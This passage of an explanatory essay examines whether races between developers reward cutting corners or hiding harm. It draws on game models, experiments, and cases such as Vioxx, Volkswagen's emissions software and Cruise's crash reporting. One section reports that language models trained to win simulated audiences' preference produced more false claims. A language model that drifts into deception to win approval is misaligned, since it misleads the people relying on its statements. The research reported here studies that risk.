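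Giving every developer a veto would prevent many harmful releases but also block good products. If the true value were +1 instead of −1, at least one of the five developers would wrongly object 58 per cent of the time. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. A developer that goes ahead when others hesitate may be right about the danger.

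### Models in which the winners spread

Researchers can study selection with evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) apply this method to a race for supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a developer can pay for safety precautions or skip them and move $s$ times as fast. Developers share some income in every round, and the first to finish gets a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Developers tend to copy more successful ones.

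When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the income along the way, we can ignore everything but the prize. If a win at safe speed counts as 1, a win at unsafe speed counts as $s$ before allowing for setbacks, because finishing sooner makes the prize worth more per round.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Unsafe developer earns | $(1-p)s$ | $(1-p)s/2$ |

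Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $1/2$ is more than $(1-p)s/2$, which means

$$p>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

But safe developers spread only if they do better on average against an even mix of rivals. For that, $1/2+0$ must be more than $(1-p)(s+s/2)$, or

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the chance of a setback is above 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without any regulation. When it is below 33 per cent, everyone does better by skipping precautions, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do more harm than good. Between the limits, all developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but the unsafe ones win and spread. This range is wider with more than two teams, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and beats the rest.

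The model also includes some chance in each round that others find out about a developer's unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing in that round. In a short race this makes little difference, because the developer can still win the prize. Han and colleagues report that the result is the same even if the developer also loses its income in all later rounds. In a long race, where most of the money comes from the rounds themselves, the chance of being found out largely decides whether unsafe developers spread.

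Suppose instead that exposure cost an unsafe developer the prize, as a setback does. If the chance of a setback were 60 per cent, a further 44 per cent chance of exposure would bring the total chance of losing the prize to 78 per cent, and safe developers would start to spread. A fine that lets the winner keep the market could therefore do little to change who wins, even if investigators often caught unsafe developers.

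*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models another version of the race, in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it. Doing so also slows the safe developer. If both lose so much speed that neither can finish, safe developers spread throughout the range of conditions in which unsafe ones would otherwise take over. In this case they never beat an unsafe rival, but they do well against each other, while unsafe developers lose the prize. Safe developers again benefit from having good partners, but this depends on knowing which rivals are unsafe.

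Developers in these models can see whether a rival skipped precautions in the previous round, and one strategy in *To regulate or not* copies the rival's last move. A developer who conceals evidence of harm hides it from rivals too, so a scrupulous rival would often not know there was anything to report or punish.

### A race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this kind of race in an online experiment, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the task, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per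 cent chance of ending each round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which erased all the points they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table shows what players could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, if they never changed their choice. It also shows how often participants chose unsafe development after the first round.

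| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 against 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 against 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 against 5 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they made unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

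The 10 per cent group, which was added later, made more unsafe choices than the 60 per cent group. But 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the other group, and the difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rules may help to explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player needs only one unsafe choice to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Other races where a small lead decides everything also reward a little corner-cutting.

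After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants copied their rivals. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, which suggests that some were more willing to develop unsafely from the start.

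The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. The researchers had not planned these analyses, so a new experiment would need to confirm the patterns.

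In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), winners made more unsafe choices than losers, with a gap of 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee that the winner of any race that isn't tied made more unsafe choices, because both players have the same number of rounds and only unsafe choices earn extra steps. The data therefore show how large the gap was, but could not have shown that safer players won.

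Both players could also see each other's choices and growing risk after every round, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players therefore had nothing to disclose or conceal, and there was no customer or bystander to warn.

The results also raise a doubt about the evolutionary models. The standard model of this game predicts that 99 per cent of choices will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. The participants' behaviour changed far less across these risk levels. To fit the model to that behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players often switch strategy at random and that success only weakly influences which strategies spread. Selection in real industries may also be slower and noisier than the simple versions of these models suggest.

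### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with AI language models. They first tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 per cent. A model can therefore make plausible choices in such a race without tracking who is winning.

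Seven other models then raced against copies of themselves, without being told what kind of company they were. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 17 per cent of the first five rounds and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 per cent, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so in 83 per cent. The human figure was 56 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54 per cent, but no single factor strongly predicted its choices, whereas the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did.

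People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four broad types and found that 99 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into the most cautious type, compared with 39 per cent of the human games. Races can select for or against caution only when the players differ in this way, because the winner of a race between identical copies is by nature no more or less cautious than the loser. If GPT-5-nano raced Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and both played as they usually do, the Gemini model would nearly always win, because the rules reward the player that makes more unsafe choices.

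In races among three to five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt briefly described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model made unsafe choices 50 per cent of the time when it was last and 63 per cent when it was leading.

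## What do experiments and older industries show?

The AI race experiments gave players nothing to conceal. Other experiments reward people for cheating or lying and compare their behaviour with and without a competitor. Records from car inspection and financial advice show how people behave when their livelihoods are at stake.

### Does competition make people less honest?

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs. They randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one design, in either its competitive or its non-competitive version. Because assignment was random, a difference in behaviour between the two versions is an effect of the incentives.

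In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they claimed more answers than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured cheating as the gap between claimed and actual scores. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants.

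Competition made behaviour worse by about 0.086 standard deviations, less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition made no difference.

The effect also varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, Huber and colleagues' estimates imply that competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. This variation may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone, but follow-up studies with other designs cast doubt on that result. Huber and colleagues also had the teams rate each other's designs,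 and the better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition.

The participants were competing with strangers for small sums. A developer about to lose a product worth billions might be more tempted to cheat, but it also has employees and lawyers who might object. In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour could help a participant win. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that this changed the effect, though they had too few designs to detect a modest difference.

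### Inspectors who need customers

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at prices the state sets. A garage that fails a polluting car may lose a customer whose repairs are worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After allowing for area and for each car's age, mileage and model, it found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, so with one more garage nearby, roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

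Three comparisons suggest that competition was responsible. At garages that tested only one organisation's own vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages. They also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The third comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's fault codes, but the car's computer then has to repeat several self-checks. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could take the test with two checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was easier with older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and hardly changed that of newer ones.

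Bennett and colleagues also argue that garages use leniency to enter the market. Each extra rival raised pass rates about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But with no rival nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's, so by their estimates new garages were more lenient only with five or more rivals nearby, and the average was 1.6. This is weak support for the claim that competition attracts dishonest entrants.

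The study is better evidence of an incentive effect than of selection, though it does not fully separate them. Its main estimates compare different garages in the same postal area. As rivals opened, strict garages may have become lenient or gone out of business. Garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed, which would make both outcomes more likely. Following each garage over time and checking whether the strict ones closed sooner would help to distinguish the two effects.

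In this market, customers wanted the false result and other people breathed the pollution. The closest parallel among technology developers is a company whose product endangers bystanders, such as the maker of the delivery robot in the earlier example. When buyers bear the risk, competition might encourage honesty instead.

### What happens to people who are caught

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) finds that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers have a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those are repeat offenders. In a 2016 working version, which covers 1.2 million advisers, Egan and colleagues report what happened to them in the following year.

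| | Misconduct that year | No misconduct that year |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry within a year, if they left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Many advisers therefore lost their jobs when their misconduct was exposed, but exposure seldom ended their careers. Those who were rehired went to firms that paid about 10 per cent less and employed more people with similar records. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive by serving customers who don't know that misconduct records are public or can't interpret them. A later article, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024), supports this idea. It reports that publicly naming the firms with the most misconduct was associated with a 10 per cent fall in misconduct.

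These figures suggest that the earlier model may overstate the penalty for exposure, because it assumed that an exposed concealer always drops out of the race. Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, and found that misconduct raised the chance of leaving the industry by about 20 percentage points. If exposure raised a developer's chance of leaving the race by the same amount, a 50 per cent chance of exposure would mean a 10 per cent chance of elimination, and the concealers' share of wins in the earlier example would rise from 57 to about 62 per cent.

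Advisers with misconduct records lost pay and status, and nobody knows how well undetected offenders did, so the data do not show that dishonest advisers did better than honest ones. Dishonest advisers did, however, gather at firms that tolerated them, which shows selection between firms.

Honest advisers add to this sorting by leaving. Gelman and Shoham (2026), in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, studied American advisers from 2004 to 2019 and counted those with no disciplinary record as honest. Each year, 17.8 per cent of honest advisers left firms where misconduct had occurred, compared with 15.3 per cent at other firms. Misconduct at a firm hardly affected whether advisers with records left. Honest advisers who left tended to move to firms with less misconduct, and in counties where more of them left, tolerant firms hired more advisers with records.

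Honest advisers were more likely to leave when the misconduct happened nearby, involved senior staff or reached the news, which suggests that they were protecting their reputations, perhaps more than acting on conscience. About 40 per cent of an adviser's client assets typically follow the adviser to a new firm, so a firm that tolerates misconduct loses money as well as staff. But these departures follow recorded misconduct. If a developer conceals evidence of harm, only the employees who know about it have a similar reason to leave.

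### Training a model to win customers

Language models can learn to deceive without anyone asking them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training reinforced the version most of them preferred. A second method also taught the model to predict the simulated people's reasons. Another AI model checked the finished texts for false or harmful content.

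The table shows results for the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat its untrained version 55.9 per cent of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
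| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou overstate the sales result in their summary. They write that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. It also depends on one of three runs of the checking model, because the trained and untrained versions scored the same in the other two.

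Results were mixed with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Llama's false sales claims rose more clearly, from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent, and populist rhetoric increased again. But false claims in election statements did not rise on average, and harmful encouragement in social media posts fell slightly.

The experiment shows selection among messages rather than among companies. One of the trained model's pitches included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Nobody had decided to lie, but training rewarded whichever pitches won. El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches, judging only which made them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could bring outside knowledge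 and punish made-up claims, whereas a false claim in the experiment could never be exposed.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Celebrex and Merck's Vioxx were rival painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Both went on sale in the United States in 1999, Celebrex a few months before Vioxx. In 2000, a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4 per cent of those taking Vioxx and 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck gave the results to the US Food and Drug Administration and published them that year. It argued that the difference arose because naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not because Vioxx had harmed them.

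In 2005, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that the published article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and that at least two of its authors had known about them in time to include them. With those three included, the Vioxx group had 20 heart attacks, not 17, and the naproxen group had four. Merck replied that the three had happened after a cut-off date set in advance, and it denied hiding the drug's risks.

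Most of the bad news was therefore public, and Merck and its critics disagreed about what it meant. Some cardiologists called in 2001 for a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart, but Merck never completed one. The answer came instead from a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, in which patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the first warning.

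Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year from 2001 to 2003, or some $7.5 billion in total. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits without admitting fault, $950 million to settle government claims over its marketing, and $830 million to shareholders, about $6.6 billion in all. Because only part of those sales was profit, Merck may well have lost money by waiting. But no one can say how much of the revenue came from concealment, because many doctors might have kept prescribing Vioxx even if the article had included all 20 heart attacks.

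Celebrex outlasted Vioxx, but its makers had also withheld evidence. In 2000, they published the first six months of results from a trial on stomach safety, although they already had longer and less favourable results. Celebrex's sales fell by almost half in the year after Merck withdrew Vioxx, because doctors had become wary of the whole class of drugs. A large trial in 2016 found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. Celebrex therefore outlasted Vioxx mainly because it was safer, and we cannot use the case to judge whether an honest company would have beaten a dishonest one.

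### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's concealment is less ambiguous, since the company pleaded guilty to it in an American court in 2017. By its own admission, employees realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that met new US emissions limits and still appealed to buyers. They designed software that detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The company could then sell its cars as "clean diesels" to drivers who might otherwise have bought a hybrid.

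Volkswagen's 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to AEI, an American think tank. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and told regulators that a voluntary recall would fix it. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public in September 2015, about seven years after the cars went on sale.

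Volkswagen's cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. That is about €2,700 per car, probably more than it earned on most of them. Volkswagen also stopped selling diesel cars in the United States, so it lost the race in which it had cheated. Yet in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. The company disputes investors' claims that it told the markets too late.

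Other carmakers' emissions may follow a similar pattern. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined emissions data with two measures of competition, a carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. In the researchers' models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. This fits the incentive claim but does not show that cheating carmakers outsold honest rivals.

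### Who kept the gains?

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, earned about €16 million in 2014. He resigned days after the scandal broke and denies wrongdoing. In 2021, he agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, less than his 2014 earnings. Two other employees, an engineer and a compliance manager, went to prison in the United States. Concealment can therefore do a company great harm and still benefit some of its managers.

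The effect on shareholders also depends on when they buy and sell. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, and Merck's fell 27 per cent on the day it withdrew Vioxx. Investors who had sold earlier got a price that did not reflect the danger, and their buyers took the loss. The $830 million that Merck paid to shareholders came from the company itself, so its owners in 2016 were paying for statements made more than a decade earlier. Early investors in a start-up can also profit from a hidden danger if they sell before it is exposed, even if the start-up later fails.

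### A company that stopped in time

Johnson & Johnson had nothing to conceal when it recalled the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, because someone had poisoned the capsules in shops and the deaths were already in the news. Yet the recall is the usual example of a company benefiting from openness, because the brand regained most of its market share within about a year.

Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib is closer to a case of harm discovered late. By December 2006, Pfizer had spent about $800 million on it, and several rivals were developing similar drugs. An independent board monitoring a trial of 15,000 patients then reported 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial, announced the reason and gave up the drug that weekend. Its shares fell by about 11 per cent on the next trading day.

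Pfizer remained one of the world's largest drug companies after it stopped developing torcetrapib. Roche, Eli Lilly and Merck later abandoned their own versions of the drug, so none of them captured the market Pfizer had given up. Pfizer also had advantages that many developers lack. It was earning more than $12 billion a year from another cholesterol drug, Lipitor, and torcetrapib was not yet on sale. The deaths would also have been hard to hide, because the monitoring board had seen the figures before Pfizer did.

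## What happened in the self-driving car race?

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. Waymo was owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise mostly by General Motors (GM). Waymo went on to build the largest robotaxi service in the United States, while GM shut Cruise's service down. Cruise had lost its permit after failing to tell regulators how one of its cars had injured a woman. This suggests that concealing harm makes a company lose the race, but other companies in this race that withheld evidence, or were accused of it, had different results.

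### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reports that the software misclassified the accident as a side-on collision.

Cruise had to explain the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A November 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, describes how it did so. On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems cut that part off. That afternoon,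 Cruise filed a written report on a form that asked for details of events before, during and after the crash, and again left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account in a second report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise that day. According to Dan Luu's condensed version of the outside investigation into the crash, the DMV later complained that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

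Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM, conducted the outside investigation. Cruise says the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the briefings on 3 October. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meeting with the mayor's office, according to thevergetoday's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*.

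IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that Quinn Emanuel blamed the widespread reliance on the video to disclose the dragging on a narrow concern with correcting news stories that said the Cruise car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. Cruise had already lost its permits by then.

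In November 2024, Cruise admitted to more than the law firm had found, accepting responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The law firm's finding can still be right, because it concerned the spoken briefings, whereas the criminal charge concerned the written report.

The fines were tiny for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, on top of the $1.5 million that NHTSA had imposed that September, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 penalty from the California commission that regulates taxi services. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the three penalties came to about 0.02% of its investment.

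Losing the permits did much more damage. Within weeks, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled the software in 950 cars and lost its chief executive. In December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A year later, GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM might have made the same decision without the crash, but Cruise would have been a year further along and still had customers in San Francisco.

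Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had told the truth. The DMV said it suspended them because Cruise had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were unsafe. Cruise would have had to fix cars that could drag a trapped pedestrian whether or not it admitted the fault. But it might have got its permits back sooner if regulators had only had to check the repair and not also decide whether to believe the company.

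### The duty to report crashes

A federal order required Cruise to file a written account, so NHTSA could compare it with the video. Until 2021, the agency depended mainly on early-warning reports. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these were not enough because manufacturers filed them only once a quarter, and only if somebody had already claimed that a defect was to blame. The reports also did not identify which vehicles had automated systems.

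In June 2021, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, that do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that control both steering and speed while a human stays responsible. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave one out just because the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

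The duty to report begins when a company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment took effect in August 2021 and the second in May 2023. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the second made some changes the industry wanted and wrote down reporting practices NHTSA already required. There was talk of repeal when the Trump administration took office in 2025, but NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) kept the reporting duty but relaxed it. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to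 hospital or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA said the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, even though its own follow-up often did not start for several days.

The third amendment also removed the requirement to report some crashes. For example, if another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash unless it meets one of the criteria for a serious one. Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products, criticised these exclusions and said the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

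In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA rejected requests to make companies report near misses and total mileage, or have their reports independently verified (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). The agency argued that verification would delay the reports and that it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints. The current reporting order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

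The order makes it riskier for a developer to leave something out. Cruise's account of the first impact, like the delivery-robot company's summary in the earlier example, may have contained no false sentences. But Cruise had to report on the form what happened after the crash, so prosecutors could treat the omission as a false record.

However, crash reports are only one of NHTSA's sources. When it investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software broke traffic laws, NHTSA listed 62 complaints, 4 news reports and 14 reports filed under the order. About one in six of these came from the companies' mandatory reports, and most came from the public.

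The order also covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report an engineer's prediction that a car will fail to recognise a pedestrian, though a separate law requires manufacturers to report safety defects. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes, and so have more to report, than one whose cars do not. This gives a company that fears bad publicity a reason not to collect the data.

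### Uber's warnings and TuSimple's old command

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

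Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, warned senior colleagues by email that the cars were routinely getting into accidents. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that some safety drivers lacked proper training. The news site The Information published the warning nine months after Herzberg's death.

The email reached people who could have acted on it, but Uber had only five days to do so before the crash. The safety board blamed the crash mainly on the inattentive driver and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the other causes. It traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of staff in each test car from two to one. The evidence fits corner-cutting better than concealment, although the public sharing the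 road with the cars did not know about the problems.

An earlier incident looks more like concealment. In December 2016, an Uber test car ran a red light in San Francisco, and Uber publicly blamed human error. Two months later, The New York Times reported, citing internal documents and two employees, that the car had been driving itself. Uber had also refused to apply for a California test permit, which would have required it to file public accident reports. It argued that it did not need a permit because a person monitored each car. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, which had no such permit or reporting rules.

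Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale, then handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had severely damaged Uber's taxi business. Uber stayed in the industry, and customers in some cities now book Waymo's cars through its app.

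TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, had a much less serious crash. In April 2022, one of its trucks suddenly turned left on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. TuSimple reported the crash, and regulators made it public that June. In August, The Wall Street Journal obtained an internal report showing that the truck had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old.

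TuSimple attributed the crash to human error, because the people in the cab had not restarted the system properly before switching it on. Outside experts objected that software should never obey such an old command, whatever the crew had done. More than a dozen former employees told the newspaper that TuSimple was risking safety in its hurry to put driverless trucks on the road. TuSimple replied that it had grounded its trucks after the crash and changed the software to prevent another.

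TuSimple ended its US operations and left the Nasdaq stock exchange in early 2024. It now makes animation and video games under the name CreateAI. It also agreed to pay $189 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who said it had misled them, including about safety. The crash may have had little to do with TuSimple's exit, because the company had other troubles. In October 2022, its board dismissed the chief executive over the company's dealings with a Chinese start-up, which federal authorities were also investigating.

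### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019, a man in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone while driving a Tesla on Autopilot and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car's computer had recorded what its cameras detected. According to Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site, the car sent this recording about three minutes after the crash to Tesla's servers, which confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, when lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family later asked for the recording, Tesla concluded from its own records that the car had never sent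 it.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computer. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that in October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the recording in a copy of the computer's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla's lawyer said that the company had been "clumsy" but would never have thought of hiding the recording, because it showed that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. According to Law360, a Tesla software manager testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why. The plaintiffs' lawyers were convinced that Tesla had hidden it deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of that, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs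 of retrieving the data.

Both sides could use the recording, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at that speed. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have warned the driver that the road was ending. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed Tesla's appeal as still pending in August 2026.

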